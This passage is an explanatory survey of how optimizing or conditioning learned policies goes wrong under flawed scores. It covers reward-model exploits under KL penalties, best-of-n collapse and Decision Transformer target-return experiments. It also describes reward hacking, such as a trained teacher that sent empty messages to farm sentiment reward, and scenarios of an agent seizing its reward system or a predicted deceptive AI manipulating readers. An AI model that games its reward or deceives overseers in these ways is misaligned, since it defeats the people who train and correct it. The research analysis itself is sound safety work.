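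Asking for an exact score rather than a minimum also helps, as long as good trips often earn that score. In the early-logging system, trips that score exactly 3 have an average true quality of 2.5, while trips that score 3 or more average 1.9 because some of them have errors of 50 or 500. Asking for an exact score is of little use when the target is extreme, since trips that score exactly 10 average 0.3.

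### Why a KL penalty may not help

When the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score enormously while barely departing from the imitator. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any target average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target while staying within the limit. Their proof covers settings where each action has a fixed result and the score depends only on the final state, as when a language model writes an answer. It doesn't require quality and error to be independent.

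The policy makes extreme scores more common, though still rare. Under early logging, about one trip in 10 billion scores above 10,000 points, and such trips average 20,000. Raising their frequency to one in 1,000 raises the average score by 20 points, at a KL divergence of about 0.015. Raising the average true quality by 20 points would need a divergence of 200. When true quality is light-tailed, a divergence close to zero keeps its average close to the imitator's, so almost all of the rise in the score is error.

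Such policies are only some of those that score highly, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training would more likely increase the reward and the divergence together. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed target, as some language-model training does. In that case, making rare exploits more extreme raises the score while adding little divergence, and they expect true quality to end up near the starting level. If quality and error are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, they prove that weakening the penalty instead raises true quality without limit.

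Which case applies to language models depends on their reward models, the networks that predict human ratings. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, one based on a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They used both to score 30,000 random strings of tokens (the word fragments that the models read), and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a chat model. The smaller model's scores on the random strings and Starling's scores on the chat texts roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores on the random strings were ambiguous.

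They also searched for strings that Starling would overrate. The best had a reward of 2.24, against 0.33 for the chat model's usual output. The chat model would almost never write it, since the natural logarithm of its probability was about −1,340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13.35. This is good evidence that those two models have no exploits that raise reward substantially at a low KL divergence, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. A light-tailed total reward also suggests, but does not prove, that the error is light-tailed.

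### Is conditioning gentler than learning from feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce text that a reward model rates as highly as possible, even if that means exploiting the raters' biases. The alternative is to train the model on texts labeled with their human ratings, then ask it for a highly rated text. This model learns the range of texts that earned a given rating, so it still produces varied answers. It should also exploit the raters' biases less than RLHF does if the requested rating is high but one that human writers regularly earn, because most texts with that rating earned it without exploiting those biases.

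People who make this case also admit its limits. Predicting text for every rating is harder than producing good text, and the conditioned model tends to perform worse. It still exploits the raters to some extent, and more so as the requested rating becomes more extreme, as with the early loggers in the top 1 in 10,000. Its varied answers are also less useful to an agent that has to choose one action than to someone who wants several drafts.

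Korbak and colleagues' derivation weakens the contrast. Without a KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward text, but with a penalty it keeps some of the imitator's variety. Buck argues that we can't predict which method is worse at a given level of reward without knowing how the raters' scores and true usefulness vary together.

Sam Marks replied to Buck with an example in which filtering and reinforcement learning give different results. A model's answers combine three skills. The first makes them both truer and more persuasive, the second affects only truth, and the third affects only persuasiveness. Raters can measure only persuasiveness. The skills have weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and average strengths of 1, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, so answers average 1.0 for persuasiveness and 0.7 for truth. Filtering for a persuasiveness of 2 raises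 average truth to 1.34, because both depend on the first skill. Reinforcement learning without a penalty moves all the weight to the third skill, the strongest source of persuasiveness. This also gives an average persuasiveness of 2, but a truth score of zero.

Another commenter pointed out that the gap arises because this model's weights must add up to 1, which prevents it from representing the conditioned distribution. Marks doubted that the example explains much of what happens in practice, where filtering also goes wrong under heavy selection. He took it to illustrate one difference between the methods, that training strengthens whatever causes high ratings, while filtering keeps anything correlated with them.

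### When the error depends on quality

Independence is the least plausible assumption in the theorems. Answers with errors that most readers would catch get low ratings, so the wrong answers that get the highest ratings are those that fool the raters.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, with a true quality of −10, and raters' errors on them are +30 or −30 with equal probability. The other answers follow the bell curve, and raters score them exactly. The score is then unbiased at every level of quality. But half of the harmful answers score 20, while an ordinary answer essentially never scores 10, so selecting answers that score 10 or more selects only harmful ones. Average quality falls from −0.1 to −10, and harmful answers become 100 times as common, even though the errors are bounded and so as light-tailed as possible.

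Making a score more accurate on the best outputs can also make selection worse. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the error has a standard deviation of 2 when quality is between −1 and 1, and there is no error otherwise. If the error had this size everywhere, true quality would average a fifth of any high score. With the more accurate score, nearly all very high scores come from outputs in the ordinary range, between −1 and 1, with large positive errors, because excellent outputs are rarer than errors of that size. Kwa and colleagues say average quality approaches 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because outputs near the top of the ordinary range need slightly smaller errors to reach a high score. Either way, selecting for higher scores eventually stops helping.

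Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, model dependence explicitly. They too treat optimization as conditioning on ever-higher scores. In their first case, quality and error follow a joint bell curve, with variances a and b and covariance c. As the threshold t rises,

average quality ≈ t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that the variance of true quality, a, is larger than the variance of the error, b. With a = 4 and b = 1, true quality makes up 80% of a high score when quality and error are independent, 71% when their covariance c is 1, and all of it when c = −1. The share is larger when the covariance is negative because the error tends to be negative when quality is high, so reaching a high score takes more quality. They call this kind of flaw benign because quality keeps rising, even though its correlation with the score fades to zero among the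 selected outputs.

The assumption a > b matters because it rules out a negative numerator. If errors vary more than quality and are strongly negatively correlated with it, say with a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the same formula gives −t/6. Each extra point of score then corresponds to a sixth of a point less true quality. This describes raters who are more impressed by bad work than by good work.

In the second case, quality has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and very large errors occur when quality is low. Selecting for higher scores then drives average quality toward zero, its lowest possible value. In one setting, the chance of an error above y is 1/y². Only about one output in 400 scores above 20, and those outputs have an average quality of about 1/400. In this model, quality falls faster when errors have a lighter tail, the opposite of what the independent case would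 suggest.

The ceiling on B holds for any kind of error, but without independence, little can be predicted about average quality. Average quality then depends on what the outputs with the largest errors are like, which the tail of the score doesn't reveal. A participant in the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post on the same research, concluded that almost nothing is predictable without independence, which is nearly right for average quality but overlooks the ceiling on B.

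### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest way to condition a language model on a high score is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than n times as likely as before, so n corresponds to 1/q for a quantilizer.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each question and measured how often the selected answer was correct.

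| Benchmark | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Gao and colleagues had earlier also found that true performance falls under heavy optimization, for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality would not cause this fall. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed, so they suspect that error and quality are dependent. Yu and colleagues likewise attribute the fall to unusual answers, which are more likely to be selected as n grows and whose scores depend more on spurious patterns than on correctness.

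Khalaf and colleagues looked for the n that gives the highest true quality. They prove that under regularity conditions, true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. They state this for any bounded measure of true quality, but if true quality rises and falls several times as the score's percentile increases, best-of-n can have several turning points too. Their algorithm finds the best n from a sample of answers that have both the flawed score and a true quality score, so someone has to judge true quality for at least that sample.

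They also tested a softer rule that picks among the n answers at random, with exponential weights. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between score and true quality at the top. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, the softer rule with the best weight beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% in true quality once n reached about 50. In tests with trained reward models, some scores conflicted with true quality throughout, and in those cases it was best to ignore the score and sample from the original model.

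Yu and colleagues instead lower the scores of unusual answers. They train a second network on typical answers to reproduce the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error is larger on answers unlike those it has seen, and they subtract a multiple of this error from the score. With the adjusted score, accuracy on GSM8K reached 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, it peaked at 18.5% and fell to 11.0%.

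Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer did better on BigBench-Hard, at 22.1% with n = 512, and on MATH-500. The second network had trained only on GSM8K answers, so its advantage didn't come from familiarity with those benchmarks. But a rule that prefers typical answers also passes over excellent answers that the model rarely writes, and a user who draws 512 answers is hoping to find one of those.

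## Asking a learned predictor for results that no demonstrator achieved

Suppose the fastest trip in the couriers' logs took 31 minutes, and the firm asks the imitator for one that takes 20. If no driver ever achieves G, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, as it did for the van at the harbour, so it is consistent with any behaviour. The ceiling P(B)/P(G) also fails, because P(G) is zero.

A trained network still produces an output when asked for a result that no demonstrator achieved. For a return-conditioned policy, the requested return is outside the range of its training inputs. Training never corrected its answers there, so what it does depends on how it happens to generalize. An operator can instead sample from a plain imitator and keep only the samples that meet G. A network usually gives at least a tiny probability to every possible output, so Bayes' rule still defines the distribution of the kept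 samples, but that distribution depends on the network's guesses about the drivers.

Suppose those guesses give a total probability of one in a million to trips no driver would make, and in the worst case all of these trips meet G.

| How often drivers meet G | Largest share of accepted trips that no driver would make |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2 |
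| Never | All |

If the drivers never meet the target G, the operator accepts only trips that result from the network's errors in imitating them. Some of these trips may be harmless, such as a legal route that nobody has tried, but the drivers' safety record is no evidence that they are safe or unsafe.

### Why an ideal imitator can't rule out strange behaviour

Better training would shrink the one-in-a-million figure, but even a perfect learner can't reduce it to zero. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues study an idealized imitator that considers every program that could predict the next action. Each program starts with a weight of 2^(−length in bits), and the imitator takes a weighted average of their predictions. An optimizer then maximizes a score while keeping its KL divergence from this imitator under a limit, much as in language-model training with a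 KL penalty.

Limiting an optimizer's KL divergence from an imitator doesn't necessarily keep it close to the demonstrators, because KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality. For example, training barely penalizes an imitator of human drivers for occasionally doing something no driver would do. An optimizer that behaves exactly like this imitator has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the drivers.

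The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any program that predicts the drivers well, and build a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E, say the van's millionth step. From then on, the twin does whatever maximizes the score. Until E happens, the two programs predict the same things, so the logs can't favour one over the other. If the twin's extra code takes Δ bits, its weight stays at 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Every program has such a twin, so when E happens, the twins together hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the weight. The imitator therefore gives the score-maximizing behaviour at least that share of its probability, and an optimizer that adopts this behaviour diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, where

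Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v × ξ) + d.

K is the length of the shortest program that specifies whatever is in brackets. U is the score, and v is the average score for the optimizer to exceed, which can be anything below the best achievable. ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The search for a good policy needs the product v × ξ to determine when to stop, and a suitable v can make that product a simple number. The constant d covers the code for the search.

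The optimizer incurs this divergence only once. If Δ is 100 bits, or 69 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms), and the behaviour lasts for another million steps, the divergence averages about 0.00007 nats per step. The formula doesn't include the drivers' conduct, so the result is the same however safely they drove.

More data hardly helps. Longer logs contain more events, so an unprecedented one takes more bits to describe, but a step number near a million takes only about 20 bits and one near a billion about 30. A thousand times as much data therefore adds only about 10 bits. Cohen and colleagues prove the stronger result that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. That event may be extremely far in the future, so this result matters less for a van with a working life of ten years.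 They also point out that developers of self-driving cars still meet unprecedented road conditions all the time, despite enormous datasets.

No computer can run the idealized imitator. To get from a high score to a disaster, Cohen and colleagues also assume that the only way to keep the score near its maximum is unsafe, such as taking control of the system that issues rewards, and that the optimizer is clever enough to find it. These assumptions fit a couriers' van poorly, but they are more plausible for a very capable agent with access to its own reward system.

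Replacing KL divergence with another measure doesn't solve the problem. Total variation distance, for example, limits the total probability a policy may move. Under that limit, optimization raises the probability of only the actions with the highest possible score, even if the imitator is perfect. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

### A teacher that learned to stay silent

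Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. The model wrote the student's lines in a student-teacher conversation. A second policy, which started from the same model's predictions and was trained with reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, and the teacher received that score, from 0 to 1, as its reward. The conversation ended at 256 tokens.

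The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty per token. Once the teacher found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning anything. They then built a limit into the network so that the teacher's total divergence over a conversation could not exceed a fixed amount, which was 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

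The teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5, and the short turns fitted more rewards into the conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The first few empty lines used much of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself gave further empty lines a high probability, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, empty lines were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although the divergence per token had halved. They advise practitioners to monitor total divergence rather than divergence per token.

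GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts. The figures below are the percentages of comparisons that the first-named teacher won, with margins of two to five points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against plain Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against plain Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

Ten nats is a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the teacher's behavior is further from human conversation than from the model that imitates human conversation. But their judgment is a guess about the training text, which may include broken transcripts with blank lines.

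The experiment was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because the teacher had learned too little. Silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so, as they acknowledge, the experiment does not test the claim that reward-maximizing behaviour tends to be simple.

### A base policy that declines to guess

Their remedy is to measure the limit against the cautious imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which takes the lowest probability that any credible model gives an action and otherwise asks for help. As long as the true model is among the credible ones, for any policy,

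KL(policy, demonstrator) ≤ KL(policy, cautious imitator).

A KL limit measured against the cautious imitator is at least as strict as the same limit measured against the demonstrator, and the divergence is infinite for any policy that might take an action the demonstrator never would. But a KL limit measured against the demonstrator still lets the policy make a rare disaster much more common.

The drawback is that there may be no policy close to the cautious imitator. At the junction in the earlier example, the imitator's probabilities were 50% for left, 30% for straight on and 0% for right. A policy that always chooses for itself must diverge from these by at least −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats, so a budget of 10 nats runs out within about 45 such junctions. If the credible models have no action in common, all the minimums are zero and every such policy is infinitely far from the imitator. The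 optimizer must therefore be allowed to choose no action, ideally with a person ready to take over. Designers can give abandoned trips a score of zero, which encourages the optimizer to act whenever its budget allows.

Nobody yet knows how to approximate the cautious imitator well for a large model. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble of networks where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the plausible models. They expect their scheme to allow decently superhuman performance, but not the best an AI could reach.

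In a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' proposal, one commenter objected that it stops working once you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another replied that if past rewards are a good guide to a new situation, past normal behaviour probably is too. The reply was that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even if they would never have thought of the steps that led there. This is a fair point about finished results, but it doesn't help with harms along the way that nobody thought to look for.

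Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, apply similar caution to a reward-seeking agent. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a huge loss, −L, is also possible. After a long run of high rewards it has much to lose, so it avoids novel schemes that could plausibly lead to −L. It also hands control to a safe mentor whenever its predicted value drops below a threshold. They prove that its average shortfall against its best mentor vanishes over time, and that its own optimizing never triggers a sufficiently simple event before a mentor has. This addresses the twins, which waited for just such an event. But the first 20-minute trip may be a simple event too, and then the guarantee also rules out the result the firm wanted.

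### From optimizing to conditioning

The theorem is about a policy that maximizes a score, and conditioning doesn't maximize anything. But its point that the imitator gives some probability to things the drivers would never do, especially in situations the logs don't cover, still fully applies.

The amplification problem applies in part to conditioning. A firm that conditions on a one-in-22,000 event uses the same 10 nats of KL divergence as the silent teacher, but it raises the probability of every trip that meets G by the same factor, whereas the teacher could use all 10 nats on one strange behaviour. If drivers meet G fairly often, most of the trips that meet it will be ordinary ones. If the researchers had sampled conversations from plain Mixtral and kept those with the highest rewards, they might have found a kind teacher or a silent one, depending on which was more common among the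 high scorers.

The twins start to matter for conditioning when the target exceeds what people achieve. Suppose a driver could reach a target by luck or talent once in a million trips, which is about 20 bits of improbability. A twin that needs 100 extra bits has far less weight, so the conditioned imitator still behaves like a lucky or talented driver. If only a score-maximizing twin can reach the target, conditioning gives it all the weight, and the imitator becomes the optimizer that conditioning was meant to avoid.

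The cautious imitator works at least as well with conditioning. If the drivers would never achieve G and the true model is among the credible ones, the imitator would not achieve G on its own either, so it responds to an impossible request by calling for help.

### When the best explanation is an AI

For a language model trained on the internet, there is a more concrete explanation for work that seems too good for a person, which is that a computer produced it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats such a model as a predictor of the world, which it sees only through the text that reaches its training data. A prompt is an observation, and the model infers the hidden facts that best explain it, including who is writing. In the paper's example, an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from exceptional human players if it was played in 1990,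 but almost certainly from a computer if it was played in 2022.

Some made-up figures show how strong this inference can be. Suppose AI systems wrote 5% of all documents, and 1 in 100 of theirs reaches a certain standard, compared with 1 in 10,000 of those by people. Among the documents that reach the standard, the odds of an AI author are

(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.0001) ≈ 5.3,

or 84%. The operator asked only for quality, and the request changed the author.

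The danger is that the inferred AI may be misaligned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt implying that a full solution to the AI alignment problem will appear within a year. People are very unlikely to manage this, so the likelier explanation may be that a deceptive AI published the "solution" to manipulate its readers. If so, an accurate predictor would write what that AI would write. The training data needn't contain such an AI, because the predictor only has to assign some probability to one existing. The predictor also needn't be superhuman for its output to be untrustworthy. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher doing their best to act as a malign superintelligence would, whose advice nobody should trust.

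They also argue that careful prompting can reduce this risk only so far. A superintelligence that already existed could fake any observation, so the model's probability that one exists sets a floor on the risk. If that probability is 1 in 10,000 and people would produce the requested document once in a million times, the superintelligence is about 100 times as likely as a person to be the author.

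Most of the proposed precautions aim to make a human author more plausible. An operator can ask only about the near future, or describe a world in which something has held AI back, such as the loss of the chip factories or a nuclear war that some researchers survive. But observations of such an unlikely world are themselves suspicious. Training only on older text lowers the minimum probability that the model gives to an AI author, but it leaves out all the newer data. Removing AI-written text from the training data might teach the model that its sources are always human, but some of that text may slip through, and a powerful AI could get people to write what it wants. Splitting research into short parallel tasks keeps each request modest, but the operator can't feed the results back in, because a year of research that appears overnight is even less likely than one that takes a year. And if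 each sample has an independent chance p of a deceptive author, the operator should expect about one such sample in every 1/p.

The last precaution is to ask for no more than the model can do. The operator tries a series of increasingly unlikely conditions, measures the results and stops when quality stops improving, because going further makes the model more likely to predict an AI author without improving the output. Even with all these precautions, Hubinger and colleagues consider it essentially impossible for conditioning alone to safely produce results that no conceivable human society could achieve.

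*The case for predictive models*, a forum post written about a year later to defend the approach, concedes that a model that can predict the real world can't necessarily predict hypothetical ones. A critic in the comments found the safety proposal extremely dubious, partly because operators can't easily tell what a prompt has led the model to assume. If they try prompts until the outputs look better, the critic argued, they are optimizing against their own judgement much as reinforcement learning does. The critic also thought that relying on conditioning alone would mean waiting for bigger models, and that these are riskier than smaller models used to their full ability. The defender replied that the bigger models are coming anyway.

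### Do models infer authors from quality?

For the argument to work in practice, a model has to recognize AI writing, associate it with high quality and take on the traits of the author it infers. The evidence for recognition is the strongest. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave 72 models a text and asked who had written it and who had supplied its ideas. The share of cases where a model got both answers right rose from 27% for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 91% for Claude Fable 5.2, and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability across models. Replacing every year in 190 dated documents with 2026 changed at most four verdicts on either question for each of three leading models, about as many as running the same prompt again. Putting an old date on a prompt may therefore not persuade a strong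 model that a person wrote it. But the researchers asked the models directly about authorship, so the results don't prove that the same inference shapes the models' writing when nobody asks.

Some evidence suggests that models associate quality with AI authors. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) reports that when models compared two texts, the one they claimed as their own was usually the one they preferred, with preference explaining 61% to 89% of the variance in recognition. *Know Thyself* (2025) found that models asked to name the system behind a text often credited good writing to a few leading families, such as GPT and Claude. Every possible answer in that test was an AI, so it can't show that a model would choose an AI over a talented person.

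Whether a model takes on the inferred author's traits is harder to test. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models noticeably more misaligned, while extra documents about aligned AI cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. This is good evidence that training text about AI systems shapes how a model behaves, and it suggests adding documents about aligned AI as a precaution. But the researchers varied the training text, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worry about the effect of a single demanding request.

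In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a mechanism in which models learn to simulate many characters from their training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a prompt could also shift which character is speaking. Anthropic is less confident that the account is complete, or that it will still hold for systems with longer and more intensive later training. Such training might fix the assistant's character so firmly that a request for brilliant work hardly changes it.

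### Falling back on ordinary output

A model asked for a result that no demonstrator achieved may produce something ordinary. Hubinger and colleagues prompted a version of GPT-3.5 with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that "there is no single solution" and continued in general terms. This is good prediction, since most documents with such a title don't contain a full solution. The prompt conditions on a claim of quality, which is easy to make. If one in a million documents with a grand title lives up to it, adding the title to a prompt barely raises the quality of the output or the risk.

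Requests for text from the future seem to produce a similar result. GPT-3.5 tended to write from the standpoint of the present and used "today" for the current date, even when explicitly told not to. Another version often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, though it had accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100. Hubinger and colleagues conclude, with little confidence, that the model treats text about the future as fiction. The return-conditioned network that fell back on its demonstrators' usual behaviour in a maze is another case, though its input is a number, so it isn't judging whether to believe a claim.

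The language-model evidence is thin. It consists of a few samples from 2022 models that had already received further training, and the fallback disappeared easily. When the researchers put "ARC Technical Report", which refers to an alignment research group, before the same title, the model wrote a report claiming a full solution, though they couldn't tell whether this was its best attempt. To get real attempts more reliably, they suggest training on text labelled with its true date and web address, so that an operator can request a page from a trusted site in a later year. They also suggest adding signed testimonials from experts. These measures make the prompt stronger evidence that the page is real, but the output then depends on what the model infers about how the page came to exist.

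## Experiments with game-playing and robot policies

Video games and simulated robot tasks have exact scores, so researchers can measure how a policy's results change as the operator asks for a higher score. Many of these experiments use D4RL, a public collection of recorded runs by simulated robots. On its scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Three of its robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, earn reward mainly for moving forward.

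### Asking for more within the recorded range

Chen and colleagues trained Decision Transformers on several tasks and ran each one with a wide range of target returns. On every task, the return the model earned was highly correlated with the target. On the Atari game Pong, and on HalfCheetah and Walker, the two were almost equal. On another Atari game, Seaquest, the model earned more than the best episode in its data when given a target above that episode's return. This is a modest extrapolation, because the data were a small sample of weak games. The model still played poorly, scoring 2.5 on Seaquest in the main comparison, on a scale where a professional player scores 100.

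The gain from a high target over plain imitation depends on which demonstrators produced the records. The figures below average Chen and colleagues' scores for the three robots.

| Records | Plain imitation | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One policy of medium skill | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| The stored experience of a policy as it learned to reach medium skill | 22.9 | 62.0 |
| Half from a medium policy, half from an expert | 58.7 | 100.8 |

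With one demonstrator of steady skill, conditioning did not improve performance on average. With demonstrators of mixed skill, it roughly matched the best policy in the records but did not exceed it. Results on individual tasks varied. On Hopper, for example, the score was 82.7 with the learner's records and 67.6 with the medium policy's. But the overall pattern fits the theory, in which asking for a high return mostly selects among the demonstrators.

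To do this, the model needed several recent steps as input. With only the current step, its Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the history lets the model identify which of the recorded policies it is continuing. A plain imitator trained on many drivers needs the history for the same reason.

Conditioning had a large effect in a small grid world where success was rare. The agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward only if it picks up a key in the first and reaches the door in the third. The training episodes came from random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. After training on 10,000 episodes, plain imitation succeeded on 1.6% of attempts and the Decision Transformer on 94.6%. With 1,000 episodes, of which only about 30 would have been successes, the Decision Transformer still succeeded on 71.8%. Cloning only the successful episodes worked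 about as well in both cases, at 95.1% and 69.9%. Raising the success rate from 3% to nearly 100% multiplies it by about 30, so anything else the successful episodes had in common could also have become about 30 times as frequent.

On Atari, cloning only the best records did much worse than the Decision Transformer. Chen and colleagues used 500,000 recorded steps per game, so the top tenth was 50,000 steps. A clone of those scored 2.5 on Pong, compared with 106.1 for the Decision Transformer, and 28.5 on Breakout, compared with 267.5. The Decision Transformer seems to have learned things from the weaker records that it needed to play well, although its Breakout score varied a lot across the three training runs. On Qbert, conditioning gained nothing over plain imitation.

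Conditioning also doesn't need a reward at every step. When the researchers withheld all reward until the end of each episode, the Decision Transformer scored 107.3 on Hopper with the mixed records, almost the same as before. A leading method based on dynamic programming fell from 111.0 to 9.0. This result matters beyond robots because many real tasks, such as writing a report, are judged only once, at the end.

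### Asking for more than the records contain

*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used a much simpler network, with two feedforward layers, whose only inputs are the current situation and the desired outcome, given as either a goal to reach or the average reward over the remaining steps. Averaged over each group of tasks, it matched methods based on transformers and on dynamic programming, though it was comparatively weak on data from random behaviour. The size of the network mattered a lot, because one network has to represent the behaviour for every possible request. Error on held-out records did not reliably predict which settings would perform well, so in practice designers have to tune by running the policy.

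The target return also needed tuning. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Emmons and colleagues chose it separately for each environment. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same method with the expert's return as the target in every environment. For many of the datasets, that target is far higher than any return recorded in them.

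| Records | RvS, asked for an expert return | Decision Transformer, asked for the same | RvS with Nguyen and colleagues' repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium policy | 16.2 | 42.5 | 42.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium policy as it learned | −0.4 | 34.5 | 40.4 |
| HalfCheetah, half medium and half expert | 83.4 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Average over nine datasets | 64.6 | 66.7 | 76.5 |

A score of −0.4 is slightly worse than acting at random. RvS's results rose with the requested return up to about the best recorded return, then could drop sharply. The drop disappeared when the records included an expert, which fits the theory's coverage requirement, and it was worst when most of the recorded runs were poor. Given an impossible request in a maze, a network had fallen back on its demonstrators' usual behavior, but on HalfCheetah, RvS acted almost at random. On a real machine, that would immediately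 violate the support premise.

The Decision Transformer's performance stayed roughly level however high a return the operator requested. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the model was ignoring the target return, since a transformer receives it as a separate input and can learn to give it no weight. When they merged the return and the situation into a single input, the modified model followed the target closely, but its performance degraded quickly once the target went beyond the data. The original model was therefore stable because its output barely depended on the target, which the operator thought was controlling it.

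The repair by Nguyen and colleagues has two parts. Training shows the model good episodes more often. For episodes in the top 5%, it also adds a random amount to the recorded return, so that the label is at least the highest return in the dataset, and still trains the model to reproduce the recorded actions. The model learns that a request for a very high return means "act as in the best 5% of episodes". If it learned this perfectly, an impossible request would work like a quantilizer with q = 5%, and the probability of a bad event B would be at most 20 times the demonstrators' rate. Nguyen and colleagues didn't design the repair to provide this bound, but it is a simple way to give meaning to requests that otherwise have none.

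Capping every request at the best recorded return didn't work equally well everywhere, though it seems simpler. For RvS on one Walker dataset, requesting 80% of that return worked better than requesting all of it.

### Policies that barely respond, and critics that respond too much

By 2026, researchers were measuring how closely a policy's return follows the target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* varies the target from the lowest to the highest return on the D4RL scale, runs the policy 30 times at each target, and computes the root mean squared difference between the target and the achieved return. A Decision Transformer trained on HalfCheetah's medium dataset had an error of 29.2.

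If the targets run evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that scored 42.6 (the Decision Transformer's usual result there) whatever the target would have an error of 29.8. A policy that matched every target up to 42.6 and stayed at 42.6 for higher ones would have an error of 25.1. The measured error is close to 29.8, so the target made almost no difference to the score. On the records that Chen and colleagues used for their sweep, the error was 30.9, and perfect tracking up to the model's best score would have given 29.1. Their finding of close tracking is compatible with a large error because most of the error comes from targets that the model can't reach.

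Several recent methods raise the scores by adding a critic, a network that uses dynamic programming to estimate the expected return after each action. The policy learns both to match the recorded actions and to choose actions with high estimated returns. The table gives averages over nine D4RL datasets.

| Method | Score when asked for a high return | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |
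| QT (adds a critic) | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| QCS (adds a critic) | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT (uses a critic to order the requests) | 95.2 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS score higher than the original model but follow the operator's request less closely. On Walker's mixed records, QT's error was 63.7. A policy that always performed at QT's best level of 112.6 would have an error of about 69, so QT performed nearly at its best whatever the operator asked for. An operator who wants a slow, careful run can't get one from such a policy.

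*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proposes Q-Align DT, which uses the critic differently. During training, it raises or lowers the requested return by a random amount and compares the policy's actions under the original and changed requests. It penalizes the policy only when the higher request leads to the action with the lower estimated value. The critic learns from the actions the policy would take if the requested return were higher than the recorded one. On HalfCheetah's medium records, the method's error was 12.4, almost exactly what it would be if the method tracked requests perfectly up to its best score of 65.3. The same model, trained only to run, also did fairly well when it had to hold a particular speed, which the operator could control only through the requested return.

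These repairs weaken the safety argument. Conditioning was attractive because it doesn't maximize anything, and adding a critic brings maximization back. The paper proves that, with idealized data, Q-Align DT converges on the action with the highest estimated value as the requested return increases. At its highest setting, it then optimizes a learned score, and the ceiling P(B)/P(G) doesn't apply. QT maximizes a weighted sum of estimated value and similarity to the records, and Carey showed that the quantilizer's guarantee fails for this type of agent.

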